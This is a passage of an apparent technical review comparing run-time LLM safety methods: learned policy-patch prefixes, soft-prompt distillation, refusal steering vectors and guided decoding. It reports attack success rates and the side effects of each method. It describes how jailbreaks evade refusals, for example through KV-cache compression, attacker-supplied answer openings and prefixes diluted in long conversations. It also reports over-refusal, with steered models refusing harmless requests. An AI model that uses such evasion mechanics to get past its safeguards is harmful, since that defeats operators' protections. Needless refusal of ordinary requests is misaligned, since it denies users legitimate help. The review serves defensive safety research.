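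In Llama-2-7B, each token of a written instruction becomes a vector of 4,096 numbers, which has to be one of the 32,000 rows in the embedding matrix. Prompt tuning removes this restriction. *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications* (2026) describes the trained prompt as a matrix with one row per vector, and training can set each entry to any value. Gradient descent can therefore improve the prompt, as it does weights, without trying one wording after another. But nobody can read the resulting vectors, which suit only the model they were trained for.

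Researchers moved gradually from written to trained prompts. *JailbreakZoo* (2024), a survey of jailbreaks and defences, begins with fixed safety prompts and self-reminders, which repeat the safety instruction. Automated methods followed. Directed representation optimisation (Zheng and colleagues, 2024) trains a safety prompt's embeddings to move harmful requests towards refusal and harmless ones away from it. Robust prompt optimisation searches for a string of ordinary tokens that keeps a model refusing under jailbreaks. Prompt adversarial tuning trains an attack prompt and a defence prompt against each other, so the defence has to withstand an attack that keeps improving.

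### How a policy patch is trained

Arif, Murugesan and colleagues (2025), in *Patching LLMs Like Software*, designed a learned prefix for companies that find a safety problem in a model their customers already use. The company trains 50 vectors, called a policy patch, which customers place before every input. The patch is trained to imitate a safer model using only that model's written answers, so the safer model can come from another company or model family. For Llama-2-7B, the patch is 4.71 megabytes and the model is 13 gigabytes.

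In the main experiment, the patch had to stop models from continuing provocative opening lines with toxic text. Arif and colleagues started the patch from the embeddings of a written instruction to be helpful and generate safe responses. After training, models gave no toxic response to 82% of prompts, compared with 34% when the patch started from random numbers.

Training then has two stages. The first is supervised fine-tuning on the safer model's answers, with the model frozen and only the patch changing. The second is direct preference optimisation (DPO) on pairs of answers to the same prompt, with the safer model's answer preferred over the unpatched model's. The researchers discard a pair if the two answers are about equally toxic or if the preferred answer is itself too toxic.

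Neither stage was enough alone. After the first stage, imitation, the patched model preferred the safer answer in a pair only about half the time, no better than chance, and its toxicity stayed close to the original level. This stage shows the model good answers but never a bad one to avoid. DPO alone reduced toxicity but made the text much less fluent. Arif and colleagues measured fluency by perplexity, which is high when another language model predicts the text poorly. The DPO loss may explain the damage, because it can fall while both answers become less likely. Training by imitation beforehand gives DPO a fluent patch to start from.

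### What the patch changed

The toxicity results below give the share of prompts that led to at least one toxic response. The safer model is the one the patch was trained to imitate.

| Model | Original | Written prompt | Patch | Safer model | MMLU, original | MMLU, patched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 92.5% | 83.1% | 18.3% | 26.7% | 45.7% | 45.1% |
| Llama-3-8B | 85.8% | 89.1% | 23.3% | 17.5% | 66.0% | 65.9% |
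| Aya-23-8B | 88.3% | 90.3% | 1.7% | 7.5% | 49.4% | 44.0% |

The patch did far better than the written prompt, but that prompt was one short sentence, and a more careful one might have done better. General knowledge scores hardly changed in the Llama models. Aya reached very low toxicity, but its general knowledge score fell by more than five points.

Arif and colleagues also trained patches to make models refuse harmful requests. They used three models that they had first fine-tuned to follow instructions, with no safety examples in the fine-tuning data. The attack success rate (ASR) was 68% to 70% without a safety prompt, 28% to 57% with a written safety prompt and 0% with the patch. The patch also reduced the success rate of three kinds of jailbreak from 100% to 0%.

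These perfect scores are hard to interpret because the researchers didn't test whether the patched models still answered harmless requests. The patch learned from harmful requests paired with refusals, and a model that refused everything would also have scored 0%. In all three cases, the patched model and the safer model had the same perplexity to four decimal places. That could happen if both gave the same stock refusals to every request, though it could also be an error in the table.

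Examples from a third experiment, on gender bias, show that a patch can score well even when the model's output doesn't address the prompt. One prompt began with a friend who likes the colour gray and another with a friend who likes collecting. The patched Vicuna model continued both with the same sentences about a friend who is "very social and outgoing". Both continuations get a perfect score on explicit bias because they contain no gendered pronouns, but they have nothing to do with gray or collecting. Perplexity can't detect this because the sentences are fluent.

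### The patch compared with LoRA

Arif and colleagues trained LoRA adapters on the same toxicity data with the same two stages. Toxicity here is the highest score among several responses to each prompt, averaged over prompts. Unpatched Llama-2-7B scored 0.78.

| | Policy patch | LoRA, rank 1 | LoRA, rank 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained parameters | 0.2 million | 2.5 million | 40 million |
| Training time | 1.70 hours | 2.00 hours | 2.14 hours |
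| Extra time to generate a response | 2.5% | 22.5% | 24% |
| Toxicity | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.21 |

The patch came close to the larger adapter with about one two-hundredth of the parameters. It is faster only when the adapter is kept separate from the model's weights. A rank-16 adapter does sixteen times as much arithmetic as a rank-one adapter, yet the two slowed generation by almost the same amount, so most of the delay probably comes from running extra operations in every layer. Merging the adapter into the weights removes those operations and, with them, the whole 24% delay. The patch can't be merged this way, so a merged adapter would be faster.

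LoRA's lower toxicity isn't a firm result either. Patches of 10, 50 and 100 vectors gave toxicity of about 0.28, 0.24 and 0.14, so the longest patch, with about 0.4 million parameters, had lower toxicity than the rank-16 adapter. Raising the DPO setting $\beta$ from 0.1 to 0.3 lowered the 50-vector patch's toxicity to about 0.12 but raised perplexity from 10.8 to 13.2. The adapter might also improve with a different setting.

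Arif and colleagues also report different toxicity scores for the patched Llama-2-7B in different tables. The score is 0.2472 in the main results, but 0.0521 for a 50-vector toxicity patch in a table on combined patches. Generating more responses per prompt tends to raise the score, because the measure uses the highest-scoring response. The unpatched model scored 0.78 with five responses and 0.84 with 25. The number of responses can't explain the 0.0521, however, because the unpatched model also scored 0.78 in the combined-patch table. Comparing scores within a table is therefore safer than comparing them across tables.

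A second comparison, *Distilling Safe LLM Systems via Soft Prompts for On Device Settings* (Alfarra, Pinneri and colleagues, 2026), favours prefixes more clearly. The Qualcomm team worked with models small enough to run on a phone, with 1 to 3 billion weights stored at 4 bits each. They compared a 100-vector prefix with a LoRA adapter that had about as many parameters, which meant a rank of only 2 or 3. Two Llama models were safer with the prefix than with the adapter at every learning rate tried, sometimes by more than 20 percentage points. A steering vector at one layer made the smaller model slightly safer and the larger one less safe. All three methods used the same seven learning rates, which may not have suited them equally.

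Together, the two studies suggest that a prefix gets more safety from each trained parameter than an adapter does. An operator who can use a larger adapter doesn't need that efficiency, but it matters on a phone or when a company has to send an update to many customers.

### How the loss affects over-refusal

Alfarra and colleagues had a different teacher. They took the small model together with a guard model that replaces unsafe answers with a stock refusal, and trained the prefix to make the model behave like the pair. For each prompt $x$, the unmodified model writes an answer $y$ and the guard gives the probability $s$ that it is safe. Training then maximises

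$$s\,\min\!\Big(0,\ \log\frac{q_P(y \mid x)}{s}\Big) + (1-s)\,\min\!\Big(0,\ \log\frac{q_P(r \mid x)}{1-s}\Big)$$

where $q_P$ is the model with the prefix and $r$ is the stock refusal. The first term preserves answers that the guard approves, and the second teaches refusal where it objects. Suppose the guard considers an answer 90% likely to be safe. The second term then pushes the probability of refusing up to 10% and no further, because the minimum cuts the reward off at zero.

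A second version of the prefix minimised the KL divergence from the same target, and this loss has no cutoff. The two were about equally safe on harmful requests, but not equally useful. On 2,000 prompts labelled safe, the results for Llama 3B were:

| Model | Safe prompts refused |
|---|---|
| Original model | 27.3% |
| Model with guard | 35.9% |
| Prefix trained with the cutoff | 36.1% |
| Prefix trained with KL divergence | 84.6% |

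The cutoff may explain the difference, though Alfarra and colleagues didn't test this separately. The KL version reduced general performance by different amounts on different tests. On IFEval, which checks whether a model follows instructions, it scored 67.7%, close to the original model's 68.9% and higher than the other prefix's 65.4%. On school mathematics it scored 45.1%, below the other prefix's 48.5% and the original model's 52.5%. In the smaller Llama model, it also lowered the MMLU score by 20%.

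Even the better prefix refused too often. In one example that the researchers present as a success, a user asks how hackers distributed pirated films 25 years ago, and the patched model declines because the activity is illegal. Most of the added over-refusal seems to come from the guard, since the pair that includes the guard refused at nearly the same rate.

The measured safety gain depends on which guard model judges the responses. With a larger guard from the same family as the one used in training as the judge, the prefix raised the share of safe responses to harmful requests by about 20 points. The gain was smaller with IBM's Granite Guardian, a guard from another developer, because it rated most responses safe even without the prefix. By its ratings, the share rose from 92.3% to 98.3% in the 1-billion-weight model and from 95.8% to 98.5% in the 3-billion-weight one.

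The prefix also used less compute than the system it imitated. With 512 tokens of context, the smaller Llama model needed 2.15 billion operations per token on its own, 2.35 billion with the prefix and 4.60 billion with the guard.

### Combining patches

If patches worked like software updates, a company could train one for each problem and install them together. Arif and colleagues tried combining a toxicity patch and a gender-bias patch in sequence, with a separator between them. The last column gives the share of sentences that contain a gendered word.

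| Patches on Llama-2-7B | Toxicity | Gendered sentences |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.781 | 34.0% |
| Toxicity only | 0.052 | 30.4% |
| Bias only | 0.053 | 0.8% |
| Toxicity, then bias | 0.040 | 5.6% |
| Bias, then toxicity | 0.056 | 28.0% |
| One 100-vector patch trained on both | 0.111 | 12.4% |

The bias patch worked well when it came directly before the user's text, but did little when the toxicity patch came between them. It had been trained directly before the text, so moving it may have weakened it.

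The toxicity column is weaker evidence that patches combine, because the bias patch alone reduced toxicity as much as the toxicity patch did, although it was not trained to. If the bias patch often makes the model produce the same bland sentences, as in the Vicuna examples, that alone would lower toxicity.

Combining patches mostly failed when a third patch, for refusing harmful requests, was included. Without any patch, every prompt in the toxicity test drew a toxic response, and the model responded safely to 10% of harmful requests. The toxicity patch alone lowered the share of prompts that drew toxic responses to 43%.

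| Method for three risks | Prompts with a toxic response | Safe responses to harmful requests |
|---|---|---|
| Train one patch on each risk in turn | 85% | 94% |
| Stack separate patches | 93% | 100% |
| Average the patches' vectors | 99% | 8% |

The first two methods gained refusals but lost most of the protection against toxicity, and averaging lost both. Arif and colleagues still conclude that joining patches end to end produces a patch for several risks, but their results support this only for two risks, and only in one order. A company with several problems to fix would do better to train and test a single patch for all of them.

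### When the prefix is missing or outweighed

The patch protects a model only if the serving software inserts it. Because the weights haven't changed, a model without the patch behaves as it did when measured unpatched. The share of prompts that draw a toxic response from Llama-2-7B rises from 18.3% back to 92.5%, and the attack success rate against the models trained to refuse rises from 0% back to about 70%. An operator could also remove the patch by accident by changing one setting.

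Inserting the wrong vectors could make a model less safe than inserting none. The smaller Llama model that Alfarra and colleagues tested responded safely to 71% of harmful requests without a prefix, but to only about 50% with a prefix of 100 random vectors. A company that updates its model but keeps the old prefix might see a similar drop, although nobody tested that case.

A prefix's effect could fade over a long conversation, because its share of attention shrinks as the text grows. If each of a prefix's 50 vectors gets as much attention as an average token, the prefix's share falls from a third with a 100-token request to 0.5% in a 10,000-token conversation. The fading is an inference, since Arif et al. and Alfarra et al. tested only short requests. An adapter doesn't compete for attention in this way, because its matrices act on every token however long the text is.

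The prefix's effect may also fade less than the arithmetic implies. Models often give the first few positions a lot of attention whatever they contain, and a prefix is at the front. The prefix also influences how the model processes the user's tokens and its own earlier replies, so later tokens can pick up some of the prefix's effect through them. Researchers could test this by placing the same harmful request after conversations of different lengths and measuring the ASR with and without the prefix.

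### Cache compression

While a model answers, the serving software stores the keys and values of all earlier tokens to avoid recomputing them. This store, the KV cache, grows with every token and can take up a lot of memory. Some software compresses it by discarding the entries for tokens that have received little attention.

Compression can weaken refusals even in a model without a learned prefix. *AnchorKV* (Ni and Lao, 2026) tested the compressor FastKV on Llama 3.1 8B. The model processed every token in its early layers but only a quarter of them in its later layers. Averaged over ten runs, the success rate of automatically written jailbreaks rose from 44.0% to 50.6% when the attacker had full access to the model, and from 29.9% to 63.2% when the jailbreaks were written against a different model. Ni and Lao counted any response without a refusal phrase as a success, so some of the increase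 may come from confused answers rather than harmful ones.

They suggest that a jailbreak's wrapping attracts attention away from the harmful request, and the compressor then discards the words that would have triggered a refusal. Their fix, AnchorKV, changes each token's score for staying in the cache to

$$\text{score}_t = a_t - \lambda\,\bar a\,h_t$$

where $a_t$ is the compressor's original score, $\bar a$ is its average, $h_t$ measures how strongly the token's key points in a direction associated with harmful prompts, and $\lambda$ sets the strength. In a single run with $\lambda = 10$, attack success fell from 68% to 13%, and the average score on long-document tasks fell from 47.6 to 46.6. With $\lambda = 300$, attack success rose to 78%, worse than with no correction.

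The fix makes the compressor more likely to discard tokens that look harmful, which is hard to reconcile with the explanation. It may work by removing so much of the request that the model can't answer it. The measured increase under FastKV is therefore more reliable than the explanation for it.

Ni and Lao didn't test a learned prefix, so its behaviour under compression also has to be inferred. The prefix's keys and values are stored in the same cache as those for the rest of the text. With a 50-vector prefix and a 1,950-token request, a compressor that keeps a quarter of the positions keeps 500 of the 2,000. It will keep the prefix only if those vectors score highly, and a long jailbreak that attracts most of the attention could push them out. An operator can prevent this by setting the compressor never to discard the prefix, which in this example would reserve a tenth of the remaining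 positions.

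## Safety added to a model's activations at run time

In steering, the serving software adds a vector directly to the residual stream, which avoids the competition for attention that can weaken a prefix. For safety, the vector usually follows the refusal direction that Arditi and colleagues found.

### Building a refusal vector

Sheng, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaSteer*, built refusal vectors from 720 harmful prompts. They ran each model on the prompts, sorted them by whether the model refused or answered, and took equal numbers from the two groups. For each layer, they averaged the activations at the last token of the prompt and subtracted:

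$$r = \mu_{\text{refused}} - \mu_{\text{answered}}$$

Arditi and colleagues compared harmful prompts with harmless ones. Here both groups of prompts are harmful, so much of what they have in common cancels out, and the difference should mostly reflect the model's tendency to refuse.

The software then changes the activation $h$ at the chosen layer to

$$h' = h + \lambda r$$

where $\lambda$ is the strength. Suppose activations had only two coordinates, averaging $(3, 1)$ for refused prompts and $(1, 2)$ for answered ones. The refusal vector would be $(2, -1)$, and a strength of 0.5 would move an activation of $(1, 2)$ to $(2, 1.5)$, halfway to the refused average.

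Researchers find the right layer and strength by testing, because no formula gives them. They mostly steer the middle layers. A strength that works in one model is little guide to what will work in another, because the models' vectors and activations differ in length.

### Why a constant push causes over-refusal

Adding a constant vector moves every request the same distance towards refusal. Suppose a model refuses when the activation's coordinate along the refusal direction is above 3. A plain harmful request is at 4, a jailbreak at 1, a harmless question about how to kill a Python process at 1.5 and a request for a recipe at −2. Adding 2.5 moves the jailbreak to 3.5 and the Python question to 4, so the model now refuses both. The recipe request only reaches 0.5, but adding more than 5 would make the model refuse it too. Jailbreaks cause this problem because they work by making a harmful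 request's activations more like those of a harmless one.

Sheng and colleagues added their refusal vector to the models' activations on every input. For Llama 3.1 8B, the average attack success rate across seven kinds of jailbreak fell from 52% to zero, but the model also answered only 4.0% of XSTest's harmless questions, down from 92.4%. Qwen2.5 7B still answered 71.6% of those questions, but its score on school mathematics fell from 96% to 1%.

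A constant vector can do less damage than this. Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *When Are Sparse Feature Interventions Actually Localized?*, added a refusal vector to Gemma 2 9B at several strengths. At the highest strength they compared, the share of harmful answers fell from 90.8% to 14.2%, while accuracy on school mathematics fell only from 70.0% to 67.7%. In Sheng and colleagues' test of the same model, the constant vector reduced the mathematics score to zero. The strength and the choice of layers therefore matter a great deal. But Luo and colleagues reported no over-refusal score for this experiment, and the earlier example suggests that the model would start refusing harmless questions that sound alarming before its mathematics got worse.

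Some researchers try to refine the vector but still add it to every input. The Surgical method separates the part of the vector linked to mistaken refusals from the part linked to justified ones. In Sheng and colleagues' tests, it lowered Llama's ASR to 17% and preserved its mathematics score, but the model answered only 62.0% of the harmless XSTest questions. Most later methods instead make the intervention depend on the request.

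### Deciding whether to steer

CAST (conditional activation steering) compares the prompt's activations with a stored pattern for harmful prompts and adds the refusal vector only if the similarity passes a threshold. SafeSwitch makes the same kind of decision by applying a trained probe to the model's internal state. *ALTSTEER* (Kwon, Lim and colleagues, 2026) compares both with AdaSteer, which varies the steering strength, and with its own method, AltSteer.

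| Model and method | Harmful requests refused (BeaverTails) | Harmless requests answered (XSTest) | School mathematics (GSM8K) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, original | 74.9% | 93.6% | 74.6% |
| CAST | 83.2% | 87.6% | 0.4% |
| SafeSwitch | 88.8% | 78.8% | 73.8% |
| AdaSteer | 75.2% | 94.4% | 71.8% |
| AltSteer | 73.8% | 93.6% | 74.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, original | 81.4% | 96.8% | 82.9% |
| CAST | 86.1% | 93.2% | 1.1% |
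| SafeSwitch | 90.2% | 74.4% | 82.1% |
| AdaSteer | 80.2% | 90.4% | 7.4% |
| AltSteer | 82.1% | 95.2% | 83.2% |

In tests by Kwon and colleagues, CAST's trigger classified mathematics problems as harmful, so the models stopped solving them. Sheng and colleagues got the same result, with CAST scoring zero on mathematics in all three of their models. Both groups were comparing CAST with their own competing methods, and a more careful choice of threshold might have prevented the failure. Kwon and colleagues set the threshold with CAST's own search procedure, on data that didn't include these mathematics tests. A trigger can therefore separate harmful from harmless prompts well in its calibration data and still activate wrongly on an ordinary kind of request missing from that data.

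SafeSwitch avoided this problem and refused the most harmful requests, but it also refused many more harmless ones. With a trigger, over-refusal still occurs, but its source is the classifier rather than the vector. If the classifier labels a question about killing a Python process as a threat, the steering is applied at full strength.

AltSteer's trigger measures how closely the prompt's activations point along the refusal vector, averaged over all $L$ layers:

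$$s(x) = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\cos\big(h^l(x),\, r^l\big)$$

The software steers if $s$ is above zero. In a test on Llama, 95.9% of the prompts that triggered steering were harmful, but the trigger missed 23.5% of the harmful prompts. The trigger fires when the model is already likely to refuse, so it is poorly suited to catching requests the model would otherwise answer. Refusals on BeaverTails hardly changed.

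AltSteer mainly aims to make refusals more useful. It adds a second vector, which Kwon and colleagues computed as the difference between refusals that offer an alternative and bare refusals. As the response goes on, the refusal vector weakens and the second vector strengthens. By token 128 of a possible 512, they are at half and one and a half times their initial strengths, respectively. The share of Llama's responses to harmful requests that contained a safe alternative rose from 22.4% to 61.1%. However, the share of alternatives that were unsafe also rose, from 8.6% to 18.0%. Because alternatives had become much more common too, the share of responses containing an unsafe one rose from about 2% to about 13%.

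### Varying the strength

AdaSteer adjusts the push for each input, using one direction for harmfulness and another for refusal. In principle this is gentler than a trigger, because a borderline request gets a small push rather than the full push or none. In Kwon and colleagues' tests, it worked well on harmless requests to Llama but badly on Qwen, where mathematics accuracy fell to 7.4%. It also cut Qwen's refusals of the harmful requests in JailbreakBench, another test set, from 95% to 71%.

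AlphaSteer learns how strongly to push from examples of harmful and harmless prompts. It replaces the fixed vector with the output of a matrix $\Delta$:

$$h' = h + \lambda\,\Delta h$$

The matrix should produce nothing for harmless prompts and the refusal vector for harmful ones. If the columns of $H_b$ are the activations of many harmless prompts, the first requirement is

$$\Delta H_b = 0$$

This is the null-space condition. It requires every row of $\Delta$ to be perpendicular to every harmless activation. To meet it, Sheng and colleagues write $\Delta = \tilde\Delta P$, where $P$ is a projection that removes everything lying along the harmless activations and keeps the rest. They then choose $\tilde\Delta$ so that

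$$\tilde\Delta P H_m \approx R$$

where the columns of $H_m$ are the activations of harmful prompts and every column of $R$ is the refusal vector $r$. This is a regression with an exact solution, so it takes no gradient training.

For example, suppose all harmless activations lie along the first coordinate, as $(2, 0)$ and $(5, 0)$ do. The projection keeps only the second coordinate. If a typical harmful activation is $(3, 2)$ and the refusal vector is $(1, 1)$, the solution is

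$$\Delta = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0.5 \\ 0 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}$$

The harmful prompt gets the full vector $(1, 1)$ and both harmless prompts get nothing. But an unusual harmless prompt at $(2, 0.5)$ gets a quarter of the vector, and a well-disguised jailbreak at $(3, 0.2)$ gets only a tenth.

In a real model the condition can hold only approximately. Sheng and colleagues used more than 14,000 harmless prompts, while an activation in Llama 3.1 8B has 4,096 coordinates. The activations from that many prompts almost certainly have some component in every direction, which leaves no exact null space. The method therefore takes the 60% of directions in which harmless activations are smallest and treats those activations as zero there. As a result, it slightly changes the activations of harmless prompts, and there is no guarantee that the change stays small for prompts unlike those in the sample.

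Because every target is the same vector $r$, the solution simplifies from a full matrix to $\Delta h = (w \cdot h)\,r$ for some learned vector $w$. AlphaSteer scores each activation with a weighted sum and multiplies the refusal vector by the score, so it belongs with the methods that vary the strength. Like the adapter that separated the two requests in the earlier two-coordinate example, it adds a rank-one function of the activations rather than a constant vector.

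The results for three models were:

| Model and method | ASR, average of seven jailbreaks | Harmless requests answered (XSTest) | School mathematics (GSM8K) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, original | 52% | 92.4% | 81% |
| Constant vector | 0% | 4.0% | 65% |
| AlphaSteer | 8% | 91.2% | 84% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, original | 79% | 97.2% | 96% |
| Constant vector | 0% | 71.6% | 1% |
| AlphaSteer | 3% | 95.6% | 95% |
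| Gemma 2 9B, original | 75% | 82.0% | 79% |
| Constant vector | 1% | 6.0% | 0% |
| AlphaSteer | 2% | 79.2% | 79% |

AlphaSteer kept most of the constant vector's protection and barely lowered the other scores. None of the seven kinds of jailbreak appeared in its training data. It did worst on requests written in code, which still succeeded 37% of the time against Llama. The harmless prompts in its training data included 900 problems from a mathematics benchmark's training set, which probably helped it avoid CAST's failure. The mathematics scores are therefore weaker evidence than the XSTest scores of how it would treat unfamiliar harmless requests.

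### Guiding the output distribution

A related group of methods leaves the activations alone and changes the probabilities from which the software draws the next token. SafeDecoding, introduced by Xu and colleagues in 2024, runs the model alongside a safety expert, a copy fine-tuned with LoRA to refuse harmful requests. It combines their probabilities:

$$P(y) = p_{\text{base}}(y) + \alpha\,\big(p_{\text{expert}}(y) - p_{\text{base}}(y)\big)$$

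If the model gives "Sure" a probability of 0.7 and the expert gives it 0.1, an $\alpha$ of 0.5 lowers the probability to 0.4. A larger $\alpha$ gives the expert more influence on harmless requests as well.

Shen, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *Light Alignment Improves LLM Safety via Model Self-Reflection with a Single Neuron*, use the same correction only when a gate opens. The "neuron" in the title is this gate, a small formula outside the language model that imitates a biological neuron. At each token $t$, the software measures how much the two models disagree:

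$$I_t = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_y \big|p_{\text{base}}(y) - p_{\text{expert}}(y)\big|$$

This is 0 if they agree completely and 1 if they have no likely tokens in common. The gate adds up recent disagreement while older values fade:

$$v_t = \Big(1 - \frac{1}{\tau}\Big)v_{t-1} + I_t$$

Once $v$ reaches a threshold, the software corrects that token and resets $v$. With $\tau = 2$ and a threshold of 1, disagreements of 0.6 at three tokens in a row bring $v$ to 0.6, 0.9 and 1.05, so the software corrects the third token. A disagreement of 0.9 followed by one of 0.1 brings $v$ to 0.9 and then 0.55, so it corrects neither token.

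Before answering, the base model also rates the request from 0 to 10 for severity and three other kinds of risk. The software combines the ratings into one score. If the score is above 5, $\alpha$ is 0.9 for the whole response, and otherwise it is 0.1. The main results for Vicuna 7B, a model with weak safety training, and Llama 3.1 8B were:

| Model and method | ASR, prompts rewritten by another model (PAIR) | ASR, first ten tokens supplied | School mathematics (GSM8K) | Harmless requests handled well (FalseReject) |
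|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna, no defence | 76.0% | 66.7% | 21.5% | 79.2% |
| SafeDecoding | 4.0% | 65.8% | 10.5% | 49.9% |
| Neuron gate | 6.0% | 4.9% | 17.8% | 65.0% |
| Llama, no defence | 10.0% | 50.0% | 81.5% | 22.0% |
| SafeDecoding | 8.0% | 52.4% | 68.7% | 29.7% |
| Neuron gate | 2.0% | 3.3% | 78.8% | 16.5% |

SafeDecoding did almost nothing when the attacker supplied the start of a harmful answer. The neuron gate handled this much better, partly because Shen and colleagues trained its expert to recover from harmful openings. But giving SafeDecoding's expert the same training hardly helped, so how the two models work together seems to matter too. The gate also increased false refusals in the paper's own results, although the paper says it did not. The FalseReject score fell by 14 points for Vicuna, 5.5 for Llama and 15 for a Qwen model.

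### What each method costs per token

An 8-billion-weight model needs roughly 8 billion multiplications for each token. In a model whose activations have 4,096 coordinates, the additional work is:

| Method | Extra work for each token |
|---|---|
| Constant vector | 4,096 additions per steered layer |
| CAST | A similarity check and an addition, a few thousand operations per steered layer |
| AlphaSteer | One matrix multiplication per steered layer, about 16.8 million multiplications |
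| SafeDecoding | A second model of the same size |
| Neuron gate | A second, smaller model, plus one self-assessment per request |

AlphaSteer's matrix adds about 0.2% more computation per steered layer, and storing it as the two vectors $w$ and $r$ would reduce that to a few thousand operations. AdaSteer should add about as much computation as CAST, since it only compares activations with two directions. The computation SafeSwitch adds depends on the size of its probe.

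Guiding the output takes much more computation. SafeDecoding roughly doubles the computation while it is active. The neuron gate runs its expert at every token, even when it makes no correction, because measuring disagreement requires both sets of probabilities. With a 1-billion-weight expert beside an 8-billion-weight model, this adds about an eighth to the computation. Shen and colleagues measured 17.8 tokens per second, compared with 17.0 for an earlier method that also uses a small expert.

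### How steering one behaviour moves others

Vectors can also change behaviour that nobody meant to change. Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025), in *STEERINGSAFETY*, tested five steering methods on three models with 17 datasets. They steered the models to answer harmful requests, to make fewer factual errors or to show less bias, then measured everything else. They call the unintended change entanglement:

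$$\text{entanglement} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{d=1}^{N}\big(y_d^{\text{steered}} - y_d\big)^2}$$

where $y_d$ is the model's score on dataset $d$ and $N$ is the number of datasets outside the target category. If one score out of four changes by 20 points and the others stay the same, entanglement is 10.

Reasoning was the most stable category, with entanglement below 2%. Social behaviour (such as flattering the user) and moral and political judgements changed most, by over 10% in Llama 3.1 8B. The changes were also hard to predict. Steering against factual errors moved Gemma's political answers to the left and Llama's to the right. In Llama, steering against one kind of factual error also weakened refusals, even with steering limited to selected inputs. The harmfulness experiments pushed models towards compliance, so they don't show what a refusal vector would do to the other scores.

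In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) tested how steering vectors for unrelated traits affect refusals. They built vectors for nine traits, including sycophancy, openness to experience and a tendency to make things up, by comparing activations on multiple-choice answers that did or didn't show the trait. They then measured attack success rate (ASR) in six models with 3 to 32 billion weights. Depending on the trait, steering raised ASR by up to 57 percentage points or lowered it by up to 50 (the paper writes these differences with percent signs). The change was usually below 15 points on plain harmful requests but often exceeded 30 with simple jailbreaks.

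A trait vector's cosine similarity to the refusal direction predicted its effect on ASR better than the trait's meaning did. Sycophancy vectors usually raised ASR, as one might expect, but a vector for coordinating with other AI systems lowered it, which is less obvious. Under one kind of jailbreak, the correlation between cosine similarity and the change in ASR was −0.92 to −0.95 in five of the six models, but there was almost no correlation in the smallest model.

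If overlap causes the change, removing it should help. Li and colleagues subtracted the part of each trait vector $v$ that lies along the refusal direction $\hat r$, scaled to length one:

$$v_\perp = v - (v \cdot \hat r)\,\hat r$$

With $v = (3, 4)$ and $\hat r = (0, 1)$, this leaves $(3, 0)$. In the five larger models, the average change in ASR shrank by only 15% to 25%, so the overlap is only part of the cause. Li and colleagues suggest that refusal uses more than one direction, or that later layers recreate the part they removed. The strong correlation is compatible with either explanation, because vectors that overlap with one refusal direction may well overlap with others.

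The same vectors also changed how often Qwen models refused harmless requests, known as over-refusal. One vector that made the models more likely to refuse jailbreaks increased over-refusal, and another that weakened their refusals reduced it.

### Steering with sparse features

Steering with more specific parts of the activations might reduce side effects. Sparse autoencoders, which SAILS used to initialise adapters, break activations into thousands of features, only a few of which are active at a time. An operator can then boost the features most closely aligned with refusal instead of steering with a single vector.

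Luo and colleagues compared this with plain vector steering on Gemma 2 9B. They matched the two methods by how far each moved the activations, relative to the activations' original length, because a comparison at default settings would mostly show which setting was stronger. Without steering, the figures were 90.8% for harmful answers and 70.0% for mathematics.

| Relative change in activations | Harmful answers, vector | Harmful answers, features | Mathematics, vector | Mathematics, features |
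|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.24 | 36.3% | 17.3% | 67.1% | 51.3% |
| 0.30 | 29.1% | 11.7% | 67.5% | 39.8% |
| 0.36 | 22.7% | 8.5% | 67.7% | 26.6% |
| 0.47 | 14.2% | 0.4% | 67.7% | 4.1% |

For the same amount of change, boosting features prevented more harmful answers than adding the plain vector but damaged mathematics far more. The feature method might just have needed a lower strength, so Luo and colleagues also compared the two at equal safety. Reducing harmful answers to 30% with the plain vector lowered scores by 3 points in mathematics and 1 on MMLU, while doing so with features lowered them by 19 and 6, which made sparse features the less precise way to add refusals to this model.

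Their experiments on weakening refusals show how much such comparisons depend on the set-up. The sparse method first looked more efficient, but its features were in only one layer, while the plain vector was spread over all of them. When the researchers confined the vector to the same layer, it had the larger effect at every strength they compared. The comparison for adding refusals covers one model and matches the total size of the change, so differences in layers could affect its result too.

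### How precise and reversible steering is

Steering changes only one direction among thousands, which is why its supporters call it precise, but many behaviours share those directions, and a small change in the activations can have a large effect on the output. AlphaSteer's results show that steering can be selective on the kinds of prompt its designers anticipated, though CAST's and AdaSteer's mathematics scores show that selection can fail badly on other kinds. In Siu and colleagues' experiments, selecting which inputs to steer usually reduced side effects without making steering less effective. It worked poorly for bias, probably because the bias questions resembled the ordinary prompts used to set the threshold.

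There is a stronger case that steering is reversible. When the software stops adding a vector, the model computes new requests exactly as it did before. Stopping in the middle of a conversation doesn't remove all the effects of steering, because the steered replies remain in the text and the cache still holds keys and values computed under steering. Recomputing the cache would replace those keys and values, but the steered replies would still influence later ones.

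Steering is also quick to revise. Sheng and colleagues computed AlphaSteer's matrices for Llama in 90 seconds, compared with 20 minutes for refusal training on the same amount of data. An operator who discovers a side effect can therefore correct it quickly, but ordinary benchmarks may not reveal the problem. In four of the six models that Li and colleagues tested for general ability, steering changed MMLU scores by 3.2 points or less. Even an operator who adds a vector only to adjust a model's tone needs to measure the model's attack success rate and over-refusal again.

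## What survives each kind of access, and at what cost

Someone who can only send text faces every safeguard the operator has switched on, whether it is in the weights or outside them. People with more access can remove more of those safeguards. Evidence is scarcest for text-only access, where few experiments cover more than two of the four places safety behaviour can live. Researchers have tested fine-tuning and tampering more systematically, applying the same training data or attacks to many models.

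### Text-only access

The existing comparisons each cover only two or three of the four places, so none tests all four against the same jailbreaks. Mou and colleagues found LoRA nearly as safe as full fine-tuning, as did Xue and Mirzasoleiman. Arif and colleagues found a learned prefix nearly as good as LoRA at reducing toxicity. Alfarra and colleagues found a prefix safer than an equally small adapter or a steering vector.

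Some evidence also suggests that steering is harder to override through prompting than a written instruction is. *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (2025) reports that trained steering withstood prompt-based attacks that defeated written prompts in the larger Gemma 3 models. This makes sense, because a user can tell a model to ignore earlier instructions but can't use a prompt to stop the serving software from adding a vector. However, the task was to suppress a chosen concept in the output, which is different from refusing harmful requests.

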